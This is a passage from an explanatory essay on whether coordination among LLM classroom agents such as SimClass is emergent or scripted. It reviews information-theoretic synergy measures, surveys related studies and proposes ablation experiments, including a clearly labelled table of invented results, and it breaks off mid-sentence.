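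The assistant's messages are more relevant to coordination because the assistant is an agent. Without classmates, they were 14% shorter in the AI course and 25% shorter in the study-skills course. The teacher's messages hardly changed in length, as expected of an agent that mostly delivers a script. The assistant may have written more with classmates present because it was responding to what they had said, which would be a case of agents affecting one another.

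But the learners also wrote more when classmates were present, and longer questions may simply get longer answers. The manager may also have saved the assistant for matters that needed a full explanation, since four classmates were available for jokes, notes and questions. An average length cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

Removing the classmates also changed the number of voices, the amount of text in the shared history, the learner's behaviour and the manager's choice of speakers. Four classmates that reacted to the learner and the lecture but not to one another might have had the same effect on the learners' messages. The same manager operated in all three versions, so the experiment cannot separate what the agents did in response to one another from what the manager arranged.

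## Measuring whether agents act as a group

Coordination is a relation between participants, so it has to be measured across several of them at once, whereas message lengths and shares of talk describe what each participant did. Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty, offers measures that cover several participants together, and researchers have recently begun to apply them to groups of language models.

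### Uncertainty in bits

One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Four equally likely outcomes carry two bits of uncertainty, and a certain outcome carries none. In general, the uncertainty or entropy of an outcome Y is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

where p(y) is the probability of each possible result. The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y:

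I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Suppose the teacher agent goes back to the slide after half of a learner's tangents and follows the other half, so there is one bit of uncertainty about what it will do. Suppose also that the Class Clown jokes about half of the tangents. If the teacher goes back after every joke and never otherwise, knowing whether there was a joke removes all the uncertainty, and the mutual information between the joke and the teacher's choice is 1 bit. If jokes make no difference, it is 0. If the teacher goes back after three quarters of the jokes and a quarter of the other tangents, it is about 0.19 bits, so even a fairly strong habit can produce a small number.

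Mutual information is symmetric, meaning I(X; Y) equals I(Y; X). It can be high because X affects Y, Y affects X, or something else affects both. Researchers who study groups over time therefore usually compare what agents do now with what happens a step later. This establishes the order of events but doesn't rule out a common cause.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

With two agents, one can ask how much their choices together reveal about an outcome, but mutual information alone does not show how that total is divided between them. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed splitting it into four parts, a method now known as partial information decomposition:

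I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

Redundant information (Red) is available from either source. Unique information (Un₁ or Un₂) is available from only one of them, and synergistic information (Syn) only from the two together. The information in each source alone is then

I(X₁; Y) = Red + Un₁ and I(X₂; Y) = Red + Un₂

For example, suppose two classmate agents vote on whether the class takes a break. The first votes at random, the second copies the first, and the class does what they vote for.

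| First vote | Second vote | Break | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 1/2 |
| yes | yes | yes | 1/2 |

Either vote alone reveals the outcome, so each carries 1 bit. Both votes together also carry 1 bit, because the outcome had only 1 bit of uncertainty. Adding the individual amounts would count the same bit twice, so the decomposition consists entirely of 1 bit of redundancy.

Now suppose both agents vote independently and at random. Under the exclusive-or rule, the class takes a break only if they disagree.

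| First vote | Second vote | Break | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 1/4 |
| no | yes | yes | 1/4 |
| yes | no | yes | 1/4 |
| yes | yes | no | 1/4 |

Someone who knows only one of the two votes still has an even chance of guessing wrong about the break, so each vote alone carries 0 bits of information about it. The two votes together determine the outcome, so the whole bit is synergy.

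Most cases are less tidy, because the equations have four unknowns and only three known quantities. Someone has to define redundancy before the rest can follow. A common choice, minimum mutual information, sets it equal to whatever the less informative source carries:

Red = min{I(X₁; Y), I(X₂; Y)}

Williams and Beer's own definition takes the minimum separately for each possible outcome and then averages.

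The amount of synergy depends on how it is defined. If the class takes a break only when two independent votes are both "yes", the outcome has 0.811 bits of uncertainty, and each vote alone provides 0.311 bits of information about it. Under minimum mutual information, those 0.311 bits are redundant and the remaining 0.5 bits are synergy. Riedl and Rosas work through the same case with another definition, under which synergy is the most information one could reveal about the outcome without revealing either vote. This definition gives 0.311 bits of synergy.

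Mathematicians have not settled on one definition of redundancy. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that Williams and Beer's measure does not fully capture it and proposes another. In *Reconsidering unique information* (2014), Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues showed that a different two-source decomposition cannot be extended to more sources while keeping every part non-negative. The number of parts also grows quickly, from 4 with two sources to 18 with three and 166 with four. According to Riedl and Rosas, the full calculation is intractable with six or more sources. SimClass has six visible agents.

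### Three tests for a group

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) avoids the full calculation by testing small subsets of agents or a single feature of the whole group. In the formulas, X_k,t is what agent k does in round t, and ℓ is the number of rounds to look ahead, normally one.

*Emergence capacity* concerns pairs. For agents i and j, the sources are their present actions and the target is their joint next action:

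I(X_i,t, X_j,t; T_ij,t+ℓ) = Red + Un_i + Un_j + Syn, with T_ij,t+ℓ = (X_i,t+ℓ, X_j,t+ℓ)

The pair's score is Syn, and the group's score is the median over all pairs, of which ten agents form 45.

The *practical criterion* requires a feature V of the whole group, such as the total of everyone's guesses:

S(ℓ) = I(V_t; V_t+ℓ) − Σ_k I(X_k,t; V_t+ℓ)

The first term measures how well the group feature's current value predicts its next value. The sum adds up how well each agent alone predicts that next value. A positive score means the group feature carries predictive information that the separate agents do not.

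Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) introduced this criterion in *Reconciling emergences* and tried it on two familiar simulations. In Conway's Game of Life, they used the types of self-sustaining pattern on the board as the group feature and got a score of 0.58. Their simulated flock scored above zero only when the birds' tendency to avoid one another was moderate. With no avoidance, the birds circled so similarly that the score was negative.

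A negative score is inconclusive because the sum counts redundant information once for each agent that carries it. If ten agents keep copying one another, the group predicts 1 bit of its future and each agent predicts that same bit, so the score is 1 − 10 = −9. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* by adding back the repeated counts. In this example, their simplest correction adds the shared bit back nine times, which brings the score to 0.

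The *triplet test* asks whether three agents predict the group's future better than any two of them:

I₃ = I(X_i,t, X_j,t, X_k,t; V_t+ℓ)

G₃ = I₃ − max(I₂)

Here max(I₂) is the information in the most informative pair among the three agents. A high I₃ means the agents' actions are closely tied to where the group is heading, and a positive G₃ means no pair contains all of that information.

Agents can get a positive score without coordinating. For example, two agents might each make a random yes-or-no choice, repeat it in the next round, and never respond to each other. Their joint next action has 2 bits of uncertainty, and each agent's current action predicts 1 bit, its own half. Both definitions of redundancy described above count these two separate bits as one shared bit, because they compare how much information each agent provides and not what that information is. The equations then give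 1 bit of synergy. The practical criterion also gives a positive score if V is the number of "yes" choices. The current value of V predicts the next one perfectly, which is worth 1.5 bits, while each agent alone provides 0.5 bits. Subtracting both agents' contributions leaves a score of 0.5 bits. The tests therefore need a baseline that keeps the agents' individual habits but removes any coordination.

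### Chance and shuffled data

Short records are also a problem because estimates of mutual information are too high on average when there are few observations. If two unrelated coins are each tossed twice, there is a one-in-four chance that both land once on heads and once on tails. One coin's result on each toss is then enough to predict the other's, so the estimate is 1 bit. In every other case the estimate is 0. The average estimate is therefore 0.25 bits, although the true value is 0, because no estimate can be negative and cancel out the overestimates.

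The bias grows with the number of possible outcomes. Riedl therefore reduced every guess to "low" or "high" and added 0.5 to the count of each combination, so that rare combinations would not have an estimated probability of zero.

The main safeguard is a null model, meaning artificial data from which the researcher has removed the coordination. Riedl used several:

| Baseline | How it works | What it removes |
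|---|---|---|
| Row shuffle | Exchanges guesses among the agents within each round | Lasting differences between agents |
| Block shuffle | Reorders the rounds in short blocks, for all agents together | Longer patterns over time |
| Functional baseline | Subtracts the behaviour of a simple agent that follows the feedback and ignores the others | Responses that need no coordination |

Riedl repeated the shuffling procedure 200 times and subtracted the median shuffled score from the real one. Some checks used 1,000 or more repetitions.

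A null model corrects only for the patterns it preserves. Riedl's main text describes a time shuffle that keeps each agent's own dynamics intact, which would account for the two agents that repeat themselves. The procedure in the appendix, however, moves blocks of two rounds for all agents at once. This partly breaks up an agent's habit of repeating itself, so some of the habit's effect could remain after the subtraction and be mistaken for synergy. The functional baseline is a stricter comparison, at least for agents that only react to the same feedback.

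### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl's experiment uses a guessing game that researchers had already tried on people. Each agent guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group succeeds if the guesses add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's guesses or the size of the group. After each round, they are told only whether the total was too high or too low.

Agents that all think alike fail at this game. Suppose ten agents face a target of 137. If they all guess 13, the total is 130, which is too low. If they all guess 14, the total is 140, which is too high. They could alternate between the two forever. One solution is for seven agents to guess 14 and three to guess 13, but they have no way to agree on who guesses which number.

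In 7,150 preliminary runs with GPT-4.1, Riedl varied the number of agents from 3 to 15 and the temperature, which controls randomness, from 0 to 1. Each additional agent lowered the odds of success by about 8%. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the odds by about 50%, presumably because random variation helps identical agents stop all acting the same way.

The main experiment had 600 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents, with 200 groups for each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt added a character for each agent, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt kept the characters and added an instruction to think about what the other agents might guess.

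| Result for GPT-4.1 | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical criterion above baseline | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | p = 0.02 |
| Groups with individually significant emergence capacity | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| I₃ above baseline | p = 0.974 | p = 0.846 | p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| G₃ | slightly positive (p = 0.026) | around 0 | around 0 |

(The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.)

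Riedl concludes that all three kinds of group have some capacity for emergence, but that only the third acts as an integrated unit directed at the goal. The I₃ results are the best evidence for this, since the difference between the prompts is very large and Riedl assigned them at random. However, G₃ is near zero, which means that pairs of agents already account for what triplets predict. Riedl suggests that each agent aligns itself with the group's overall feedback rather than forming a more complicated arrangement with other agents.

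Agents also settled into different roles. A statistical model with a separate typical guess, or a separate rate of change, for each agent fitted many groups significantly better than one that treated the agents alike. Such groups were more common when agents had personas and most common with the third prompt. One agent explained its choice by saying that others might go higher and "my 8 will help cover the lower part safely."

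The evidence for synergy is weaker than the tiny p-values suggest. On the practical criterion, only about 3.5% of individual groups were significant at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance. The overall result depends on a small shift across hundreds of groups, with a median corrected score of 0.073 after Riedl removed trends over time. The score stayed above zero in several other versions of the calculation, including one with the functional baseline.

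Emergence capacity is more sensitive to the method. When Riedl sorted guesses into three bins instead of two and removed straight-line trends, the plain and persona groups had significant synergy, but the groups told to think about others did not (p = 0.991). With the functional baseline, only the groups told to think about others had significant synergy (p = 0.025). Riedl prefers the second result because it excludes agents that merely follow the feedback. That preference is reasonable, but the finding is fragile because it depends on the choice of baseline.

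Better coordination scores did not lead directly to more wins, and the success rates of the three kinds of GPT-4.1 group did not differ significantly. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but their interaction did (coefficient 0.24, p = 0.014). With each extra unit of redundancy, the factor by which a unit of synergy multiplies the odds of success grows by about 27% (e^0.24 ≈ 1.27). Riedl's explanation is that a group needs both a shared aim, which appears as redundancy, and different contributions to it, which appear as synergy.

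Groups stop playing once they succeed, so failing groups have more rounds in which to develop elaborate patterns, and a simple comparison could make synergy look harmful. To avoid this, Riedl measured only the first ten rounds and reweighted the data to account for the roughly 23% of groups that had finished by then. A further analysis estimated that the third prompt improved success indirectly by raising synergy, but the evidence was borderline (p = 0.053).

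Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, running 100 groups for each model and prompt:

| Share of groups that succeeded | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

The three larger models generally had positive synergy scores, though not on every test. The smallest model's guesses mostly went back and forth between too high and too low. Qwen3 agents could reason endlessly about why 8 was too low and 9 too high when guesses had to be whole numbers, so Riedl added a line telling them to repeat their last guess if they caught themselves reconsidering it more than once.

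All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the study covers only one game. But it has hundreds of comparable groups, randomly assigned prompts and baselines without coordination, which the SimClass studies lack. It also shows how hard it is to keep a prompt from scripting such a result. The third prompt tells each agent to consider whether others are guessing higher or lower and to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group", so complementary behaviour was part of the script. The prompt did not say which agent should go high and which low, so the agents had to produce that division of roles through play.

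### Should claims of emergence rest on synergy?

In October 2026, Riedl and Rosas recommended this method for general use. They observe that researchers use "synergy" and "emergence" for many different things, including teams that outperform single agents and networks whose parts have joint effects. Without a common definition, nobody can compare such claims or properly dispute them. Riedl and Rosas propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about a task-relevant outcome.

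The full calculation isn't always necessary. In a study of people answering questions with an AI, Riedl and Rosas look at questions that the AI could not answer alone and that people also found very hard. Neither partner alone has much information about the answers to these questions, so the unique and redundant parts must be small. People still did better with the AI, and Riedl and Rosas attribute the remaining improvement to synergy.

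They consider several objections. One is that simpler measures would be enough. They do not want to replace those measures, but reply that ordinary mutual information mixes synergy with redundancy, so agents that copy one another can look like agents that complement one another. Another objection is that the decomposition needs too much data and computing, whereas summary measures such as O-information, which gives the net balance of redundancy and synergy, are easier to obtain. They accept these summaries as practical tools but argue that interpreting them still requires distinguishing redundancy from synergy. Their own guidelines warn that a net balance can hide how much of each is present.

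Other researchers already have tools for studying interactions among three or more parts, such as networks whose links can join several members at once. Riedl and Rosas answer that these tools describe the structure of the interactions but not what kind of information they carry about an outcome. They are more tentative in answering the objection that neurons, agents and human teams work in very different ways. They believe similar patterns of information may exist at all these levels, and leave it to future experiments to show whether this is more than an analogy.

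The case for a shared vocabulary is convincing, and so are the proposed reporting rules, which ask researchers to state the parts, the outcome, the time step, the redundancy measure and the null model. None of these choices comes from the theory. Requiring synergy is more doubtful when studying coordination. In the steak exchange, it seems likely that the teacher agent took the smart kitchen from the classmate's chef robot. If so, one agent influenced another, but their messages carry largely the same information, which a decomposition would record as redundancy. It would also record redundancy if the agents in a class gradually adopted a common nickname for a topic. An absence of synergy would not show that such agents had failed to coordinate.

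### A written rule can score the full bit

Synergy is also not evidence that a behaviour was unscripted. Suppose a programmer writes a rule that the classroom shows a quiz if exactly one of two classmates has asked a question. If each classmate asks at random half the time, neither one's behaviour alone predicts the quiz, but together they predict it perfectly. This is the exclusive-or table again, so a fully scripted quiz has 1 bit of synergy, the most that a yes-or-no outcome allows.

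Rosas and colleagues give a similar example in the paper that introduced the practical criterion. They define a system of zeros and ones whose rule tends to preserve whether the number of ones is odd or even, while everything else changes at random. Whether the number is odd or even now helps predict whether it will be odd or even next, although no single element predicts anything about the next state. They count this as an extreme case of causal emergence, even though the rule can be written in one line. This is consistent with their theory, which concerns predictive power rather than whether anyone could have foreseen or specified the behaviour.

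The reverse inference, from joint behaviour to a joint mechanism, also fails. In *Disentangling high-order mechanisms and high-order behaviours in complex systems*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2022) describe three elements that each tend to take the opposite state from their neighbours. Only two states are available, so the three can't all differ from one another. The resulting three-way pattern exceeds what the separate pairs account for, even though every influence runs between two elements. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) states more generally that different mechanisms can generate overlapping behaviour.

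For a classroom, a synergy score would therefore describe the joint structure of what the agents did, but not where that structure came from.

### One coin and a manager

The manager agent's power to make two agents' turns vary together creates a different problem. Suppose that after every tangent the manager's choice amounts to the toss of a fair coin:

| Manager's decision (M) | Does the Class Clown speak? (C) | Does the teacher turn to the next slide? (T) | Probability |
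|---|---|---|---|
| heads | yes | yes | 1/2 |
| tails | no | no | 1/2 |

In the transcript, a remark from the Class Clown always goes with a return to the lesson. The mutual information is

I(C; T) = H(T) − H(T | C) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

which looks like perfect teamwork. Now hold the manager's decision fixed by considering the heads cases and the tails cases separately. Within each group, the teacher always does the same thing, so there is no uncertainty left for the Class Clown's behaviour to remove:

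I(C; T | M) = H(T | M) − H(T | C, M) = 0 − 0 = 0 bits

The entire bit of information came from the coin. If the outcome is whether the lesson resumes, both agents provide the same bit of information about it, so a redundancy score would also be high. A test of synergy alone would avoid this error, but it would also miss every other form of redundancy, including genuine imitation.

In a contrasting example, the manager always calls on the Class Clown and then the teacher. The Class Clown is equally likely to joke or ask a question, and the teacher responds to a joke with a joke and to a question with an answer. The mutual information between their turns is again 1 bit, but here it comes from the dependence between the two agents' messages. Holding the manager's decision fixed makes no difference, because that decision never varies.

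I(C; T | M) can be zero even if the teacher responded to the Class Clown. This happens when the manager's decision completely determines what the Class Clown does, because the Class Clown then never behaves differently under the same decision. To test whether the teacher responds to the Class Clown, someone would have to change the Class Clown's turn while keeping the manager's decision the same.

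Holding a later decision fixed can also make unrelated choices look coordinated. If the Class Clown and the teacher each choose by flipping a separate fair coin, their choices are unrelated. But if the manager then calls on the assistant only when those choices differ, anyone who knows whether the assistant was called can work out one choice from the other. Holding the manager's decision fixed would therefore create a full bit of apparent coordination. Since the SimClass manager reads the conversation before every decision, an analysis would have to hold fixed only the decisions made before the turns in question.

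### From free text to variables

Riedl's agents produced numbers, but classroom agents produce text, which researchers must convert to variables before they can apply any of these formulas. They could label each turn as on or off topic, or use the Flanders categories. Such labels would miss the resemblance between a chef robot and a smart kitchen, since both turns might count only as related to the lesson. Finer labels would retain more of the meaning but require far more data. Even a yes-or-no label for each of six agents gives 64 combinations, while the AI course in the first SimClass experiment had 50 slides. With one observation per slide, most combinations would occur once or never.

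Some researchers instead measure how varied the agents' talk is. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) describes content entropy, which is calculated by sorting agents' contributions into types and measuring their variety. Persistently high entropy may mean that the agents are failing to converge. If entropy falls, they may have reached a sound agreement or dropped important information too early. *Tracing Coordination Dynamics in Multi-Turn LLM Discussions* reports a related decline in 7,500 simulated discussions with over 125,000 utterances in total. It represents each utterance as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and finds that these lists vary along fewer dimensions as the rounds go on. The agents' language evidently becomes more compressed, but they might also be repeating themselves.

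Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, found a way to avoid labels altogether. They use a language model to judge how probable a piece of text is, first with access to an earlier speaker's messages and then without:

influence of A on B = average of log₂ p(B's message | everything before it) − log₂ p(B's message | everything before it except A's messages)

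For example, if a teacher's reply is eight times as probable when the model can use a classmate's remark, the remark contributes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Goodall and colleagues divide this number by the length of the reply in tokens, the pieces of words that models process. They block the model's access to the remark while it scores the reply but leave the text in place, so the rest of the conversation stays the same.

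The measure was tested on real dialogues. In 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to give to charity, the persuader's influence on the other person averaged 1.70 bits per token, compared with 0.05 in the opposite direction. In 133 counselling sessions, therapists had about twice as much influence on clients' words in the low-quality sessions (1.62 bits per token) as in the high-quality ones (0.76). This fits a style of counselling in which a good therapist follows the client's lead. In classrooms too, more influence from the teacher need not mean a better discussion.

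A related measure splits the contributions of two texts into unique, redundant and synergistic parts. Goodall and colleagues first checked that it gave the right answers for simple rules such as copying and exclusive-or, then applied it to 325 claims in student essays, each supported by two premises. On average, the premises carried 0.63 bits per token of redundant information about the claim and 0.32 of synergistic information. When they replaced the premises with ones from other essays, the redundancy fell to 0.12. With three or four premises, the balance moved further towards redundancy.

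The version for two texts assumes that neither responds to the other, so it suits premises better than classroom turns. The measure of influence between speakers suits SimClass well. A researcher could use it to estimate how much the classmate's mention of a chef robot raised the probability of the teacher mentioning a smart kitchen, beyond the effect of the learner's wish for steak. This would require many such exchanges, because the estimate for any single message is noisy and can be negative.

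Goodall and colleagues caution that unobserved common causes can produce the same result as influence. In SimClass, these causes include the role prompts and the manager's decisions, which shape the replies but do not appear in the chat. Anyone applying the measure would therefore have to give the scoring model both along with the conversation, but Zhang and colleagues have published no log of the manager's decisions.

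## Experiments that could separate emergent from scripted coordination

In a recorded lesson, the role prompts, the manager agent and the other agents' turns all influence each message. To separate their effects, researchers have to change one and keep the others fixed. The existing comparison of SimClass with and without classmates changed several together. OpenMAIC's public code makes finer changes possible, although the results would apply to the 2026 software, not to the system behind the 2024 claim.

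### A fixed set of disruptions

Researchers should choose which pattern to look for before they run any lessons. A good candidate is the *handover* in the steak exchange, where a classmate agent connects the learner's disruption to the lesson and the teacher agent then builds on something the classmate introduced. It must be something that appears in neither the learner's message nor the slide. For example, it counts if the teacher picks up the classmate's robot, but not if the teacher mentions cooking, because the learner had already mentioned steak.

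The test set might contain 120 messages: 30 tangents like the wish for steak, 30 attempts to mock or test the system, 30 requests for an agent to do the learner's work, and 30 complaints of boredom. Each message arrives on a fixed slide, with the same saved chat history, in every version of the classroom. The learner writes nothing afterward, so the timer keeps calling the agents. This gives every version the same problem, though it can't show whether a person would return to the lesson. Another 30 ordinary questions about the slides serve as a check. If handovers are just as common after these questions, the handovers have little to do with keeping order.

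Two coders then read the transcripts, with letters replacing the agents' names, without knowing which version produced them. For each disruption, they record who first steers the class back to the lesson, who hands the floor back to the teacher, and how many turns pass before somebody writes about the slide without mentioning the disruption.

Raw agreement between coders can be misleading when handovers are rare. Suppose each coder finds handovers in 20% of exchanges and the two agree on 90%. If they labelled at random at those rates, they would still agree on 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% of exchanges. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for this chance agreement, is therefore (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69.

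Recent studies differ in how strictly they code. Wu, Zhang and Lu (2026), in *A Simulation-Based Method for Testing Collaborative Learning Scaffolds*, had two researchers code a fifth of their simulated discussions, with kappas of 0.75 for the quality of the talk and 0.73 for the type of behaviour. A language model, which agreed well with the researchers, coded the rest. Ma, Sahni and colleagues, in *AgentDynEx*, had three team members judge whether unplanned behaviour had occurred, because they thought outsiders would lack the expertise. Because these judges had built the system, their judgments are weaker evidence of emergence.

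### Six comparisons

| Change to the classroom | Explanation under test | Result in favour of emergence | Result against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete prompt lines about discipline, distraction and encouragement, then reword the rest | Written instructions produce the handovers | Handovers stay about as common under every wording | They disappear, or depend on one wording |
| Replace the manager with rotation, random choice or self-selection | The manager arranges them | The teacher still builds on classmates' turns | They occur only under the manager |
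| Hide the agents' turns from one another | Each agent responds separately to the learner | Handovers become much rarer | They stay as common |
| Let one model write all the parts | Dividing the work adds nothing | Separate agents produce handovers that the single writer doesn't | The single writer produces just as many |
| Swap the underlying model | One model has this habit | The pattern recurs on other models and in mixed casts | It occurs on one model only |
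| Shuffle turns between lessons | Turns on the same subject look connected by chance | Real pairs of turns look connected more often than shuffled ones | Both look connected equally often |

No single favourable result is enough to show that the coordination is emergent. If handovers continue after the prompt lines are deleted, they could still come from the manager. Agents could also still be following an instruction even if their handovers depend on visible turns.

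### Taking out the instructions

In SimClass, the deletions would include the teacher's instruction to encourage silent learners and continue, the Class Clown's ban on off-topic remarks, and the Inquisitive Mind's rule that everything must benefit learning. Any similar instructions would also need to be deleted from the manager's prompt, the role descriptions it receives, and any general text that the software adds to every agent's input. Ma and colleagues changed one such line in GPTeam, the open-source framework on which they ran their simulations. It had told agents to prioritize answering one another whenever silence would be rude. Someone who had read only the character descriptions might have mistaken the resulting courtesy for spontaneous behaviour.

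Deleting lines also shortens the prompt, which might itself change the output. The researchers should therefore include a control version that has the same amount of irrelevant text deleted instead. They would then reword the remaining text in, say, five ways, because a pattern that appears under only one wording is probably a quirk of that wording.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) gives good reason to expect some effects to vanish. It reports that supposedly emergent phenomena, such as herd behaviour and converging beliefs, often disappear or reverse under stricter conditions, which include keeping agents unaware of the experiment's purpose and not controlling them too closely. It reviewed 576 studies and had to judge control by reading the prompts, although it describes removing individual sentences from them as a more accurate test. That test is feasible for a single classroom. The principles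 exempt studies of how groups of machines behave, as opposed to simulations of human society, and SimClass may well qualify. Even if it does, an agent that infers from its prompt that the designers want order is still following a cue.

The poetry discussions by Wu and colleagues show how easily a prompt can build in the result. They wanted to test aids to group learning before trying them on real students, so they used GPT-4o to simulate a teacher and five students with fixed roles (Leader, Supporter, Explainer, Rebutter and Summariser). They ran ten discussions of classical Chinese poems, each in two versions. In one version the students answered directly, while in the other a prompt first had them review the poem, the teacher's instructions and their classmates' main points, and then consider what unique insight or question they could offer.

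With the thinking step, the share of student turns that repeated earlier points fell from about 64% to 43%, and the share with a new perspective rose from about 36% to 59%. Rebuttals rose from 0.5 to 1.7 per discussion. Wu and colleagues find these results consistent with theories of how people learn together, and conclude that the simulation is ecologically valid. But they had no human group for comparison, and the prompt had asked for unique contributions. The agents followed the aid, which is useful to know before a classroom trial, but the experiment can't show that real students would.

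In the version with the thinking step, the teacher gave guidance 3.4 times per discussion, compared with 5.5 in the direct version, and encouragement 2.1 times, compared with 1.1. Wu and colleagues interpret this as the teacher stepping back as students become more independent, which would be a reaction between agents. However, they also explain that only the teacher in the thinking version decided from the discussion history whether to intervene, so the teacher's instructions had changed along with the students'. Giving the thinking step to the students alone would separate the two explanations.

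A defender of SimClass could object that deleting instructions removes what the experiment is meant to study. A Note Taker with no duty to the lesson is hardly a Note Taker, and it would be unsurprising if a class without roles failed to coordinate. The number-guessing experiment gives this objection some support. Riedl found stable differences between agents only after each had received a persona, and attributes the differences between agents without personas to random variation and temporary drift.

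Researchers can delete the prompt lines that prescribe an outcome and keep those that describe each character. For example, the Inquisitive Mind's prompt can still describe it as lively and curious without requiring that everything benefit learning. To check that the roles are still distinct, coders can match unlabelled turns to characters. If they are much less accurate than with the full prompts, the roles have collapsed and the run can't count against emergence. Researchers can also restore the deleted lines one at a time to find out which ones affect coordination.

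This reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because some duties may be inseparable from a role. If handovers occur only when agents have instructions to stay on the subject, the designers wrote part of the pattern. They could still reasonably claim that they didn't write the division of labour between classmate and teacher. That claim is narrower than the one in the 2024 paper, and hiding the agents' turns would test it without changing any prompt.

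### Changing who picks the speaker

An experiment that replaces the manager should measure how often the teacher, when speaking after a classmate, builds on what the classmate said. Turn order alone would not be evidence of coordination, because a fixed rotation could always put the teacher after the Class Clown. If each speaker were chosen at random from the six agents, a classmate would speak first and the teacher second with probability 4/6 × 1/6 = 1/9, or after about 13 of the 120 disruptions. The researchers would need many more runs, or would have to look for this sequence later in each exchange.

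When agents choose for themselves when to speak, any order in their turn-taking is informative because no manager has arranged it. If every agent tries to answer at once, the manager probably produced the orderly class. The instructions for volunteering must not mention waiting for classmates, because that would script the result.

AgentDynEx shows how a hidden supervisor can complicate claims of emergent coordination. Ma and colleagues first ran 28 simulations without the supervisor, in settings that included a class with homework and students looking for prom dates. Only six finished properly. In others, the professor never announced the homework, or the agents spent the rest of the run discussing a bird. Sixteen runs contained what they call notable dynamics, meaning behaviour that fits the characters but isn't specified in their directives. Four runs both finished properly and contained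 notable dynamics.

AgentDynEx therefore adds failure conditions and milestones, such as the second homework assignment. Every 60 seconds, a language model checks the log against them. If something has gone wrong, the system can *nudge* the simulation by moving an agent to another room or making it say something. It writes the move or remark into the simulation's database, so the other agents perceive it as an ordinary event and decide for themselves how to respond.

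Ma and colleagues tested the system on seven scenarios under six conditions, for 42 runs in total. Each scenario had five milestones. Some runs used the original set-up and others used one that the system had revised after a trial run.

| | No nudges | Automatic nudges | Nudges by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average milestones reached, original set-up | 0.71 | 2.43 | 3.00 |
| Average milestones reached, revised set-up | 1.14 | 2.71 | 4.86 |
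| Milestones with notable dynamics, both set-ups | 8 of 13 | 24 of 36 | 36 of 55 |

The nudges clearly helped the simulations progress. Ma and colleagues also conclude that the nudges did not reduce emergent behaviour, but the evidence for this is weak because the runs without nudges reached only 13 milestones. If milestones are independent, a 95% interval for the effect of nudging on the share of milestones with notable dynamics runs from about −24 to +33 percentage points.

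The definition of notable dynamics is also generous. It includes handing in homework late, which the role almost implies, since a simplified sample configuration instructs students to tell the professor about late work and describes one of them as unwilling to overwork to meet deadlines.

Coordination can still emerge in a run with nudges, but the nudged turns themselves are not evidence of it. In one scenario, students kept forgetting their partners and pairing up again until a nudge made the professor intervene. The transcript shows a teacher restoring order, but the supervising model triggered the intervention. The students' reactions could still be unscripted. A fair analysis would mark every inserted turn, exclude it from the count of spontaneous interventions, and compare what follows it with what happens when it is left out. The same applies to a SimClass transcript when the manager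 calls on the teacher at a convenient moment.

### Hiding the agents' turns

In the most direct test, each agent can read the slides, the lecture script and the learner's messages, but not what the other agents have written. The program replays the order of speakers from an ordinary run, so the manager cannot change it in response. If handovers depend on the agents' reactions to one another, they should become much rarer. A few will remain, because a teacher agent can bring up a smart kitchen without another agent mentioning it first. Counting the remaining handovers shows how often this happens.

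Removing turns also leaves gaps in the conversation, which might disturb the replies. A better control replaces each hidden turn with an irrelevant one of similar length. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) used this kind of placebo in an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. Five agents had to choose among four candidates. All of them saw four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate. Another six criteria favoured the right one, but each agent saw only two of these, so the group had to pool its information.

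The agents chose correctly in 18.2% of cases after reading one another's real messages and in 24.8% after reading placebo messages, which were about other cases. Guessing would have given 25%. The comparison is rough because the placebo runs used 48% more text and the same four names recurred in every case. When an agent and its four peers all favoured the wrong candidate, the agent changed its mind 4.4% of the time after real messages and 63% of the time after placebo messages. The agents influenced one another strongly, but mostly by confirming mistakes, which explains the poor result. A classroom experiment should therefore measure separately whether one turn depends on another and whether the lesson goes well.

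Shuffling takes less work because it uses finished transcripts. With at least two runs of each disruption, researchers can pair the classmate's turn from one run with the teacher's turn from another. Coders then judge whether the second turn seems to build on the first, without knowing which pairs are real. Both turns have to come from the same disruption and slide. Pairing a remark about steak with a reply to a bored learner would remove the agents' shared subject, and almost any real class would look coordinated by comparison. Researchers should also match runs by the manager's choices, so that differences in who spoke aren't mistaken for differences in how they responded.

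### An invented result

The following numbers are invented. Each version receives the 120 disruptions once, with the same replayed order of speakers.

| Version (invented data) | Handovers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompts, turns visible | 66 of 120 | 55% |
| Stripped prompts, turns visible | 54 of 120 | 45% |
| Stripped prompts, turns hidden | 24 of 120 | 20% |

For two rates p₁ and p₂, each based on n exchanges, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

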